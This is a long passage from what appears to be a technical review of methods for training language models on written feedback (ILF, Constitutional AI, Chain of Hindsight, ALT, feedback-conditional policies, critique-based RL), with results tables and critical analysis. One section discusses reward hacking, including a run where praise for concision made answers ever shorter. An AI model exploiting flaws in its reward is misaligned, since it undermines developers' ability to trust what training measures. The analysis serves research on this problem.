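R is a reward, and β sets how strongly the ideal favours the best summaries. (In the RLHF solution β divides the reward, so there a small β has this effect.) Training brings the model π close to the ideal by minimising KL(p* ‖ π), which amounts to maximising

Σ p*(x₁ | c) log π(x₁ | c), summed over all possible summaries.

RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which is large when the model π often writes summaries that its ideal, π*, rules out. Putting the policy second, as in KL(p* ‖ π), gives a divergence that is large when the model rarely writes summaries that the ideal p* favours.

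Nobody can sample from p* directly, so importance sampling draws from another distribution, the proposal q, and weights each sample by p*/q to correct for the difference. Here, drawing from q means carrying out the first three steps of ILF. If the comments are good, q should be closer to p* than the distribution of the model's unaided summaries is.

Computing q(x₁ | c) would require a sum over every first summary and every comment that could have led to x₁. Scheurer and colleagues instead assume that q is the same for every sample, reasoning that good human feedback makes all the refinements good. Suppose the refining model writes a long summary ten times as often as an equally good short one. Correct weights would offset this bias by counting each short summary ten times as heavily, but with a constant q, the trained model learns to favor long summaries too.

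The second approximation lets β go to infinity. The best refinement of each post then gets all the weight, and the objective reduces to log π(x₁* | c), which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on one refinement per post. With an infinite β, the ideal distribution for each post normally contains only a single summary. The derivation therefore no longer supports Scheurer and colleagues' argument that ILF learns a varied distribution of good outputs, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the single best policy.

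They also judge a refinement by how well it follows the comment, which is easier to assess than its quality. This works if the comment is right, but a refinement that faithfully follows a mistaken comment will score well too.

The derivation allows any source of good outputs to serve as q, including people who write summaries themselves, so experiments are needed to tell whether comments are a better source.

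### The 2022 study with 100 comments

Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether models could follow comments. In the word-removal test, a model had to delete up to three specified offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. Only the models with 175 billion parameters succeeded more than 10% of the time, and InstructGPT, at 35.6%, did no better than the original GPT-3. This size threshold applied to the models of 2022, since Song and colleagues trained a much smaller model that could use critiques.

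For the main experiment, the researchers themselves wrote comments on 100 summaries. InstructGPT wrote 20 refinements of each summary, and a program picked the one whose text most resembled the comment. After fine-tuning on the 100 chosen refinements, GPT-3 summarised 100 new posts. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own summaries of their posts 51.0% of the time, with a standard error of 5.0 points. The rate was 35.0% for InstructGPT and 44.0% for a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries.

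Scheurer and colleagues described this as roughly human-level summarisation from 100 comments, but the evidence was weak. In a direct comparison, the ILF model beat the one fine-tuned on unrevised summaries 57.0% of the time, again with a standard error of 5.0 points, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers who wrote the comments also judged the final summaries. And the Reddit users' summaries were fairly easy to match. When paid annotators wrote summaries for the 2023 study, evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' 72% of the time.

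### Crowd workers and 5,000 comments

The 2023 study compared summaries against the annotators' own on 698 test posts. The instruction-following model was text-davinci-001, which Scheurer and colleagues call FeedME after OpenAI's training method. It wrote five refinements for each of up to 5,000 comments. The researchers then asked FeedME, using five different wordings, whether each refinement improved on the first summary in the way described in the comment. For each comment, they kept the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes".

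This beat a random choice 56% of the time, but simply taking the longest refinement beat a random choice 65% of the time. The first summaries averaged 29 tokens and the annotators' ideal summaries 41, so longer refinements probably covered more of the post. It also means that some of ILF's gain may have come from length, since the win rates make no adjustment for it. (Whether this selection step is itself a fragile reward is a separate problem.)

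Scheurer and colleagues ran two evaluations of the models they trained on 5,000 samples. Each figure is the percentage of posts for which evaluators preferred the method's summary to the annotator's, with ties counting as half. The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME without further training | 22.5 | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3 | – |
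| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' summaries | 28.9 | 35.4 |
| ILF | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| FeedME, best of 64 by reward model | above 31.3 | 45.1 |
| ILF, best of 64 by reward model | – | 50.8 |

ILF scored 2.4 points higher than imitating the annotators in the first evaluation, about one standard error if the two results are independent, and 0.6 points higher in the second. The same ILF summaries scored 4.7 points higher in the second evaluation, when evaluators ranked them alongside different competitors, so the standard errors understate how much these scores can vary. It is safer to treat the two methods as tied. Writing a comment took nearly as long as writing a summary, so if the methods are tied, ILF saves little human effort on this task.

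A tie is still surprising, because the annotators' summaries were much better than the refinements that ILF imitated. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the refinements were easier to learn. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3's average loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the annotators' summaries, so the refinements were closer to what it already tended to write. They therefore expected ILF to change the model less than fine-tuning on the annotators' summaries would. But the KL divergence from the original GPT-3 was larger with ILF, at 1.10 nats against 0.55. They measured the divergence on free-running text rather than summaries, which may explain the discrepancy.

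### Comparisons did better, and the combination did best

The reward model in the table had 13 billion parameters and learned from 5,000 comparisons by the same annotators. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries beat every fine-tuning method at every training set size. Annotators took a third as long to make a comparison as to write a comment, so the comparisons gave better summaries for much less human time. However, each answer required the computation to generate 64 summaries.

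The study compared ILF with best-of-n sampling and did not include reinforcement learning. Scheurer and colleagues chose best-of-n because it is simpler than RLHF and often competitive with it. But an RLHF policy answers in one attempt, as the ILF model does, whereas best-of-64 gets 64 attempts. The 9-point gap between ILF and best-of-64 in the second evaluation therefore doesn't show how ILF would compare with RLHF. Best-of-64 also keeps the KL divergence to at most 3.2 nats, so the reward model has less opportunity to fail than it would in a long run of reinforcement learning.

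The combined method sampled 64 summaries from the ILF model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. With a win rate of 50.8%, it was about as good as the annotators. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that comments and comparisons each provided information that the other did not.

That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it for the comments. The combination scored 5.7 points above best-of-64 with FeedME, but the two sets of 64 summaries came from different models. In the first evaluation, GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's unrevised summaries beat FeedME by 4.8 points without any comments. Applying the reward model to 64 summaries from that version of GPT-3 would have shown how much of the 5.7-point gain came from the comments.

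With only 100 comments from crowd workers, ILF's win rate was 19.6%. Fine-tuning on 100 unrevised summaries did equally well, and FeedME without further training reached 22.5%. In the 2022 study, ILF beat both with 100 comments written by the researchers. Scheurer and colleagues think an important reason for the difference was that the crowd workers' comments were more varied than the researchers' comments, which had to say how the summary could improve. The two studies also used different prompts, training settings, judges and methods of selecting refinements, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

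### How much the comments themselves added

Both studies compared rewrites made with and without access to a comment. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each kind of rewrite to the first summary and, for the 2023 study, how often the rewrite addressed the comment's main point.

| Version | Preferred to first summary, 2022 | Preferred to first summary, 2023 | Main point fixed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
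| Refinement without the comment | 50.3% | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with the comment | 60.5% | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the comment, best one selected | 67.0% | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Human summary | 60.8% | 83.2% | 74.0% |

(The human summaries are the Reddit users' in 2022 and the annotators' in 2023.)

In 2022, asking the model for a better summary without giving it a comment produced no improvement, while including a comment added about 10 points. In 2023, asking without a comment added more than 9 points, and including one added another 4.5. The comments probably added less in 2023 because those written by crowd workers were less useful to the model, and because the model already found more of the faults on its own. Selecting among the rewritten summaries added another 5.2 points in 2023, some of which was also due to the comments, since the scorer used them.

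Even with selection, 43% of the refinements failed to address the main point of the feedback. If the training set was similar, more than 2,000 of its 5,000 targets still had the fault the annotator complained about, and the model learned to imitate them.

These figures describe the refinements rather than the trained model. Neither study fine-tuned a model on refinements written without comments, so ILF's 4-point lead over fine-tuning on first summaries combines the effect of the comments with the effect of asking a model to try again, which needs no annotators.

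Scheurer and colleagues also tried training GPT-3 to write a comment on a first summary and then a refined summary. This had a win rate of 26.1%, compared with 36.0% for ILF. They attribute the lower rate to the added difficulty of writing a comment as well as a refinement, and suspect that the model, the amount of data or the settings were inadequate for the task.

### Repeated rounds

ILF is meant to run repeatedly, with new comments on the latest model's mistakes, but the main results come from a single round. Scheurer and colleagues tested more rounds on a small scale, with 100 comments in each. After two rounds, the model won 49.4% of the time against one trained on 200 first-round refinements, and after three rounds it won 50.9% of the time against one trained on 300. So collecting comments on the updated model's outputs gave no measurable benefit over collecting more in the first round.

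Training GPT-3 from scratch on the refinements from all three rounds worked better, with a win rate of 55.6%. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on one round after another makes it forget what it learned earlier. But training from scratch on the first two rounds gave a win rate of only 48.9%, and they could not explain why.

### Programs that failed their tests

ILF's selection step works much better for programming, because a program can run the code. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, using 974 basic Python tasks. The model attempted each task 30 times and failed every attempt on 321 tasks. For each of those tasks, an annotator chose a faulty program that looked easy to repair, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and repaired it with as few edits as possible.

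In one of their examples, the task is to add up every other number in a list, but the model's program adds up all of them. The feedback comment describes the error and suggests taking every second element before summing. The refined program does this and passes the tests.

At first the model could barely use such comments. With the right comment in the prompt, 2.0% of its repairs passed, compared with 0.4% when the comment was about another task. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the model on 44 comments paired with human-written repairs, which raised the pass rate with the right comment to 19%. This copy produced at least one working repair for 78 of 128 further tasks, and the original model learned from those 78 programs. The table gives its success rate on 100 test tasks, alongside the results of training on other programs.

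| Training programs | Passes in one attempt | Passes within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Solutions supplied with the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's refinements after its own comments | 25% | 59% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF refinements | 36% | 68% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 22% to 36%, but 22% was the score of a model made worse by training on the dataset's solutions. The original model scored 26%, so the gain over it was 10 points. ILF's lead over training on human repairs was only 3 points, which could easily be chance on 100 tasks. The dataset's solutions gave a poor result for the same reason as in summarisation. The model assigned low probability to more of them than of the repaired versions of its own code, so they were probably harder to learn from.

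Chen and colleagues count 122 comments, 44 for the refining model and 78 for the final one. This excludes comments on the 50 tasks for which no refinement passed. A comment and its repair took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. The refining model did not need special training. When GPT-4 wrote the refinements from the same human comments and two worked examples, the final model passed 32% of the time.

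This is stronger evidence for comments than the summarisation results are, because the model had failed each of these tasks in all 30 attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would have had nothing to keep from those attempts, whereas ILF obtained a working program for 61% of the tasks. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a post by the same researchers, therefore suggests using comments to guide a model's exploration. However, the 44 human repairs also contributed to the 61% success rate, and Chen and colleagues did not test the trained refining model without comments.

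InstructGPT's comments were much less useful than people's. According to *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), a preprint of the study, human comments addressed an average of 1.8 bugs and InstructGPT's 1.1. InstructGPT's comments sometimes described a faulty program as correct. InstructGPT also wrote the refinements in that test, so the 11-point gap between its 25% and ILF's 36% isn't entirely due to the comments. Chen and colleagues expected the difference between human and model feedback to shrink as models improved.

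### Constitutional AI: the model writes the critique

By then, a model had already taken over writing the feedback in another domain. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels of harmful outputs. They started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke harmful answers.

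In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app for it. The assistant is then automatically prompted to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer to reflect this critique, it advises against the idea. The process can be repeated on the new answer, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short list called the "constitution". Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final answers, without the critiques or principles.

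This method is very close to ILF, but it revises each answer several times instead of using a selection step, and people supply about ten general principles instead of commenting on every output. Bai and colleagues found that answers revised after a critique were less harmful than answers revised without one, even though the critiques came from the same model that had written the harmful answers. Recognising that an answer helps with a break-in is presumably easier than finding a bug, which may be why model-written critiques worked here and did poorly on code.

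After the critique stage, the developers still used a learned reward to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. They had a model compare pairs of answers according to the principles, then fitted a reward model to these comparisons and to human comparisons of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues describe the critique stage mainly as preparation that moves the model towards acceptable answers, so that reinforcement learning requires less exploration. Reinforcement learning then improved the assistant significantly.

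### What later methods kept

GPT-3 and CodeGen-Mono are long out of date, and so is much of the procedure. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) notes that in this early work people usually supplied the feedback, and developers applied it offline to improve single replies. Recent methods more often use feedback from a model during training. Tayal and colleagues note that some later methods also show the model the critique during training, so that it can learn how a particular complaint leads to a particular correction.

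Later work still trains a model to do without feedback what it, or another model, can do with feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes work by Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) in which a student model imitates a teacher's corrections of the student's failed attempts. The student can improve even when the teacher is the same model with access to extra information. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the policy makes a second attempt after reading a judge's feedback and is trained to produce the improved behaviour without that feedback. Reinforcement learning also rewards the second attempts, so the model gets better at using feedback as well, which ILF never trained the final model to do.

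*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to the reward model. A weaker grader reads an expert grader's feedback on an output and writes its own assessment. The researchers discard assessments that mention the feedback, then fine-tune the weaker grader to write the remaining ones without seeing the feedback. The weaker grader learned as much from the expert's written feedback alone as from feedback that came with the expert's scores and reasoning. Developers can therefore use written comments to train a scorer for new outputs, which removes one of the main advantages comparisons had over ILF.

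## How does a model learn by reading outputs and feedback together?

Under ILF, the model never sees a mistake beside its correction. Chain of Hindsight, the method of Liu and colleagues, puts a worse output and a better one into the same training sequence, with phrases that say which is which. For the post about the boyfriend, a sequence might read:

> [the woman's post] a bad summary is: She wants to know whether to ask her committed boyfriend if he lied. a better summary is: She thinks her boyfriend lied about seeing an old flame. He denied it once, when they were both drunk, and she wonders whether to ask again.

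The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a prompt, two outputs and a human preference between them.
2. Choose a template at random and insert the outputs.
3. Fine-tune the model to predict the sequence, with the loss covering only the outputs and not the phrases around them.
4. When someone uses the model, add a positive phrase such as "Good" after the prompt and let the model continue.

For the sequence above, the loss is the negative of

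log π(worse | post, "bad") + log π(better | post, "bad", worse, "better").

That follows the paper's formula, but the paper's text also describes averaging the loss over the last output alone, which would make the first output serve only as context. Under the formula, training makes the rejected summary more likely, but only after a phrase that marks it as bad. The loss has no term that makes any output less likely, so the method avoids the instability of a reversed loss. It also needs no reward model.

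The two outputs in a pair are often similar, so the model can predict most of the second by copying the first. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid a random 0–5% of the earlier tokens during training, which is about two tokens at most in a 48-token summary.

Conditional fine-tuning also puts a label before each output, but each training example contains only one output. In Chain of Hindsight, the second term of the loss teaches the model how a better summary differs from a worse one, but at test time the context contains no worse summary. Some templates put the better output first, and these train the model for the test-time case, as conditional fine-tuning does. Anything extra the model learns from seeing pairs has to carry over to prompts that don't contain one.

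### The human evaluations

Liu and colleagues trained on three sets of human comparisons, covering answers to questions, assistant dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. Their base models were GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and the OPT family. They then hired 75 people to compare outputs from Chain of Hindsight with those from one other method at a time. The labellers judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives percentages averaged over these criteria. The remaining judgements were ties.

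| Other method | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Summaries: other preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
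| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Labellers comparing Chain of Hindsight with RLHF called 24.0% of the summary pairs and 39.8% of the dialogue pairs ties. Chain of Hindsight's lead on summaries was largest for coverage, at 49.2% to 28.9%, compared with 47.9% to 31.6% for coherence and only 38.7% to 31.8% for accuracy. Longer summaries tend to cover more, and Liu and colleagues report no adjustment for length. The dialogue labellers read old conversations in which the researchers had replaced the assistant's replies with the models' replies, rather than talking to the models.

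The RLHF baseline looks weak. Chain of Hindsight led it by 14.5 points on summaries, close to its 15.8-point lead over supervised fine-tuning and more than its 12.7-point lead over conditional fine-tuning. If those gaps are comparable, reinforcement learning added almost nothing over supervised fine-tuning, although Liu and colleagues say they tuned it for the best results. Dubois and colleagues found that PPO clearly beat both kinds of fine-tuning. So the result is good evidence against one RLHF run on open models of about 6 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence against RLHF in general.

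The results of Chain of Hindsight also depended on model size. On summaries, it did slightly worse than the fine-tuning baselines with smaller models and better than them with larger ones. This is plausible because the method relies on the model's ability to compare two texts in its context. In a separate test, the researchers asked models for a summary and then twice for a better one. The model trained with Chain of Hindsight improved on its earlier attempts and the RLHF model did not. The Chain of Hindsight model had apparently learned something about comparing summaries, a skill that the ordinary test-time prompt doesn't use.

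A later comparison had the opposite result. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B using several methods on the dialogue dataset that Liu and colleagues had used, then scored the models' outputs with a reward model not used in training. Chain of Hindsight scored 45.0, below supervised fine-tuning (48.8), RLHF (48.9) and direct preference optimisation (52.8). It also came last among the trained models on two larger versions of the dataset with a third response to each prompt.

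This result isn't conclusive, because a reward model is a poorer judge than a person and the paper was introducing a competing method, which scored 55.4. RLHF also barely beat supervised fine-tuning, so the RLHF baseline may have been weak too. Even so, a method that substantially outperforms RLHF should at least beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data, which this one failed to do.

### How much the words contributed

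Liu and colleagues described Chain of Hindsight as learning from language, but a program generated all of that language from ratings. To measure how much the fuller phrases helped, they trained a second version with only binary labels. Labellers preferred the full version in 15.1% of comparisons and the binary version in 10.6%, and called the other 74.3% ties. (The paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6% instead.) The binary version still beat RLHF by 42.4% to 32.1%, a lead of 10.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the full version. Most of the advantage over RLHF therefore came from something other than the fuller phrases, most likely from having both outputs in the context.

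*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that wording matters. Its method, ALT, trains on one output at a time. A reward model sorts the policy's summaries of each post into five grades. A program puts the matching word, from "Excellent" to "Horrible", before the prompt, and the policy learns to produce the summary from that word and the prompt. The researchers then ask the policy for "Excellent" summaries, grade those and repeat the process. An older method, Quark, does the same with five newly invented tokens instead of words.

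GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's 50% of the time, but preferred Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time. ALT expressed its grades in words and Quark used new tokens, but the grades carried the same information. Words presumably worked better because the model had already learned roughly what an excellent summary was, whereas it had to learn the meaning of the new tokens from scratch.

ALT matched PPO using 19,000 training prompts to PPO's 116,000, which the paper presents as a gain in efficiency. But ALT sampled and graded 96 summaries per prompt, about 1.8 million in all, and its reward model was trained on the 2020 dataset of human comparisons. The saving was in prompts, which usually cost less than human labels and rollouts.

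When Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the five grades with free-form comments from GPT-3.5, the gains disappeared. After six rounds, GPT-4 rated the model's summaries better than the starting model's 51% of the time and better than PPO's 33% of the time. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, though it was more consistent when choosing from a fixed list. Free-form comments also seldom repeat, which probably makes them harder to learn from. The model trains on thousands of summaries labelled "Excellent", but perhaps only one or two with any particular comment. Somebody also has to decide which comment to put in the prompt at test time.

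### The feedback-conditional policy

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, published in September 2025, returned to free-form comments and explained more clearly what the model should learn. In this method, as in ALT, the feedback describes the output that the model is learning to write. Given the comment "leaves out his denial", the model learns to write a summary that leaves out the denial. The developers then ask for a summary that would earn praise. Tayal and colleagues group the two methods together and describe ALT as learning to map critiques to corrections, but neither method uses corrections.

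Suppose the starting model π_ref writes output y for prompt x, and a reader responds with feedback f. By Bayes' rule, the outputs that lead to a particular piece of feedback have the distribution

P(y | x, f) = π_ref(y | x) × P(f | x, y) / P(f | x).

The feedback-conditional policy (FCP) is a model trained to approximate this posterior. Suppose the starting model writes a good summary 10% of the time and a faulty one 90% of the time. If a reader would call the good summary "clear and complete" 80% of the time and the faulty one 5% of the time, the ideal policy conditioned on that feedback writes the good summary 64% of the time.

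The posterior for praise is also the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = 1 and a reward of log P(praise | x, y). The method therefore targets the policy that this scalar reward would produce, but nobody has to compute the reward. When the reader is a person, developers can't compute it, because they can collect the person's comments but not the probability of each one.

A more familiar way to reach the same distribution is to sample from the starting model until the reader gives that praise. In the example, 12.5% of summaries get it, so conditioning can make no summary more than eight times as likely as before. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with praise as the filter therefore targets the same ideal policy. Any advantage over it has to come from learning that distribution better, which the model can do because it also trains on the outputs that got other comments. A complaint that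 a summary is incomplete may help it learn what "complete" means.

Training has two stages. In the offline stage, the researchers put each comment before the prompt, between two markers, and use supervised fine-tuning on every output with its own feedback, maximising log π(y | x, f). No one has to sort the comments into good and bad. In the online stage, the model gets a prompt with a piece of praise, writes an output and receives new feedback on it. It then trains on that output with the new feedback in place of the praise. If the praise was "clear and complete" but the summary leaves out the denial, the output becomes an example of an incomplete summary.

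### Results against scalar rewards

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* reports experiments on reasoning problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the feedback and scored each answer, and the researchers used the scores to train with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over five mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

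| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Offline, FCP did slightly worse than rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so the extra comments did not make up for the missing filter. With the online stage, it matched the best scalar method in both columns. Its 0.3-point leads are too small to be meaningful, since changing how many prompts the model answered between updates moved its mathematics score by 3.4 points. GRPO might also have done better if a program, rather than GPT-5-nano, had checked the mathematics answers.

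Still, matching GRPO is a much better result than ALT got from free-form comments, though a lot of the difference may be due to a newer feedback model. The quality of the comments mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5-nano wrote two versions of each comment, one in the style of a professional reviewer and one in the style of a casual user, who made remarks such as "I'm satisfied with the final result". In a smaller set-up, the reviewer's comments led to 35.3% accuracy in mathematics and the user's to 32.8%, both well above the untrained model's 27.0%. Real users' comments may be less informative than those of a model imitating them.

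The direction of prediction mattered. Critique fine-tuning, which trains a model to write the comment after reading the answer, lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 9.1% with the same feedback, though it had worked in earlier research with long, detailed critiques.

The paper says that the method works without verifiers, scalar conversion or data filtering, but the experiments used some of each. The researchers dropped problems on which the model's eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, then kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise for the online stage.

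### The argument about reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is measured. The researchers argue that FCP avoids reward hacking because the policy never optimises a score. As evidence, they point out that GPT-5-nano's scores rose less for FCP than for GRPO later in training, while the two methods had about the same accuracy.

This test is weak because GRPO's accuracy was as good as FCP's, so its higher scores did no visible harm, and both methods reached their best accuracy within 30 steps. Demonstrating that FCP is immune would require a run long enough for GRPO's accuracy to fall while FCP's held up. The mathematics also gives little reason to expect immunity. If a reader tends to praise padded summaries, conditioning on praise makes padded summaries more likely. The size of this shift is limited in a single round of conditioning,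 but the limit grows with each online round, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Something like this happened in the experiments. When the praise mentioned concision, the model wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano confirmed that they were concise, and training on those answers made the next ones shorter still. The loss became unstable. The researchers fixed this by removing praise about length, after which answers grew steadily longer. Developers make the same kind of fix when a reward model favours a superficial feature, and in both cases someone has to notice the feature first.

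### Asking for praise the model has rarely seen

If a model rarely writes excellent outputs, its training data will contain few examples of high praise. If one output in a thousand receives unqualified praise, 20,000 training pairs will contain about 20 examples of it. Under the theory, the trained policy is guaranteed to match the posterior only for feedback that occurs in the data.

The researchers propose that language models can recombine what they know. An image generator trained on captions about bananas and captions about surfers can draw a banana surfing. Similarly, a language model trained on feedback like "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong" may be able to write something correct and concise. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments hardly test it. Half of the answers in the offline data were correct, so praise can't have been very rare, and the filter had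 removed every problem that the model always failed.

The FCP model responded to the feedback in its prompt. On one mathematics benchmark, its accuracy was 68.5% when the prompt contained full praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. But with the comment "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code", accuracy fell to 53.9%, below that of the untrained model, even though the comment calls the answer correct. Presumably the model had learned to associate remarks about superfluous code with weaker answers, and reproduced the weakness along with the code. A developer who writes the praise by hand could run into the same problem without realising it. Song and colleagues avoid choosing any wording by training the model to work without feedback at test time.

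The extreme case is a training set with no praise. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) trained models to write responses conditioned on written judgements of them, using 1,317 examples in which every response had faults. Meta's chat-tuned LLaMA 2 fell from 81.1% to 36.7% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of text-davinci-003. The test prompt in the paper contains no judgement, so it didn't specify that the response should be good, and the model apparently produced more of the faulty kind it had trained on. On a summarisation task whose training data included praised outputs, the same method improved the model considerably.

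Their own method, contrastive unlikelihood training, makes a different use of praise. It shows the model a faulty response twice, once after the real criticism and once after invented praise, and compares the probability of each token. A token counts as faulty if

P(token | criticism) > λ × P(token | praise),

with λ set to 1.1 or 1.2. Training then makes the faulty tokens less likely and the rest more likely. When the researchers penalised every token in the faulty responses instead, training failed to converge.

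With the same 1,317 examples, this method raised the chat model's score from 81.1% to 90.7%, and that of the LLaMA 2 model without chat tuning from 1.9% to 61.1%. Part of its lead over the conditioned version probably comes from training on prompts without judgements, the format used in the test. But the result still shows that a written criticism can help locate an error within an output, which a score for the whole output can't do. In the faulty summary of the boyfriend post, it might well help locate the word "committed", but not the missing denial.

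## Can critiques be added to reinforcement learning, and do the gains hold up?

Reinforcement learning can include critiques by giving the model a second turn. The model answers a prompt, a critic comments, and the model answers again with the comment in view. Training has to improve the first answer, because the model won't have a critique when someone asks it a question. The simplest method is to reward both answers, but the model can then earn reward by getting better at following critiques instead.

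Song and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. After GRPO on single answers, the model solved 37.3% of puzzles at the first attempt. After GRPO on pairs of answers with a critique in between, the model had learned to use critiques, but its first attempts were no better, solving 35.2% of puzzles.

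### Training the first answer on the second

The first of Song and colleagues' two methods is a form of self-distillation:

1. The model answers a prompt several times.
2. A critic comments on each answer.
3. The model reads each answer with its comment and answers again.
4. Training raises or lowers the probability of each second answer given the prompt alone, depending on its reward.

This method resembles ILF, which also trains a model to write the corrected output without seeing the comment. Unlike ILF, which only trains the model to imitate corrected outputs, it can also make a second answer less likely if that answer is still wrong.

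Training raises or lowers an answer's probability according to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. GRPO would use the average reward of the second answers as the baseline. Suppose one of eight first answers is right, and all eight are right after the critique. The average is then 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though seven of its eight first answers were wrong. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers. That average is 0.125 here, so each correct second answer gets an advantage of 0.875. The updates then shrink only as the first answers improve.

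There is a complication, because the model wrote the second answers with the critique in view. Importance sampling would correct for this by weighting each one by

π(second answer | prompt) / π(second answer | prompt, first answer, critique).

This ratio is a product over tokens. If every token in a 200-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004, so a few answers with unusually large ratios can dominate an update. Song and colleagues got more stable training and better results by leaving the ratio out, but the update is then a biased estimate of what would improve the first answer.

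### Predicting the critique

The second method keeps the reward on both answers and adds a loss for predicting the critic's words:

−log π(critique | prompt, answer)

This is the loss in Song and colleagues' argument about rare successes, and it lets the model learn even when every answer fails. In earlier experiments with the feedback-conditional policy, training a model only to write critiques cut its mathematics accuracy to a third, so it probably matters that this loss is added to reinforcement learning rather than replacing it. A model trained this way can also critique its own answers during use. In tests of up to five rounds of self-critique, most of the improvement came in the first few.

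The table gives first-attempt accuracy in per cent. The names in brackets are the training sets for the mathematics tests.

| Test | No further training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | Training on second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
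| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems. On MATH500, a separate collection of competition problems, the gains are 2 to 8 points. Rewarding both answers generally doesn't improve the first, but it did on Binary Matrix. The model almost never solved those puzzles alone, so presumably the critiques led to its earliest successes and the skill carried over to its first answers.

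On LitBench, a creative writing test that a model grades from 1 to 10, the two methods scored 8.8 and 8.4, compared with 6.8 for GRPO. But Feedback Descent, which improves text without changing the model's weights, scored 8.25.

### How much comes from the critic?

The critic in these experiments was Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters as the learner. A critic that can solve a puzzle can give away much of the solution while explaining the mistake. The learner then trains on an answer that comes partly from the larger model, and GRPO had no access to that model.

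Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence that told the model only whether its previous answer was correct. Self-distillation worked much less well with this sentence than with the full critique, so the gains depend on more than a second try and a verdict. But the replacement removed both the critique's wording and the larger model's knowledge, so the test can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two would take a critic no stronger than the learner, or a comparison with training directly on the larger model's solutions.

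The baselines learned from automatically checked answers or from a model's scores, so the results don't show how critiques compare with RLHF trained on human comparisons. The same is true of most later work.

### Rereading an answer with the feedback in view

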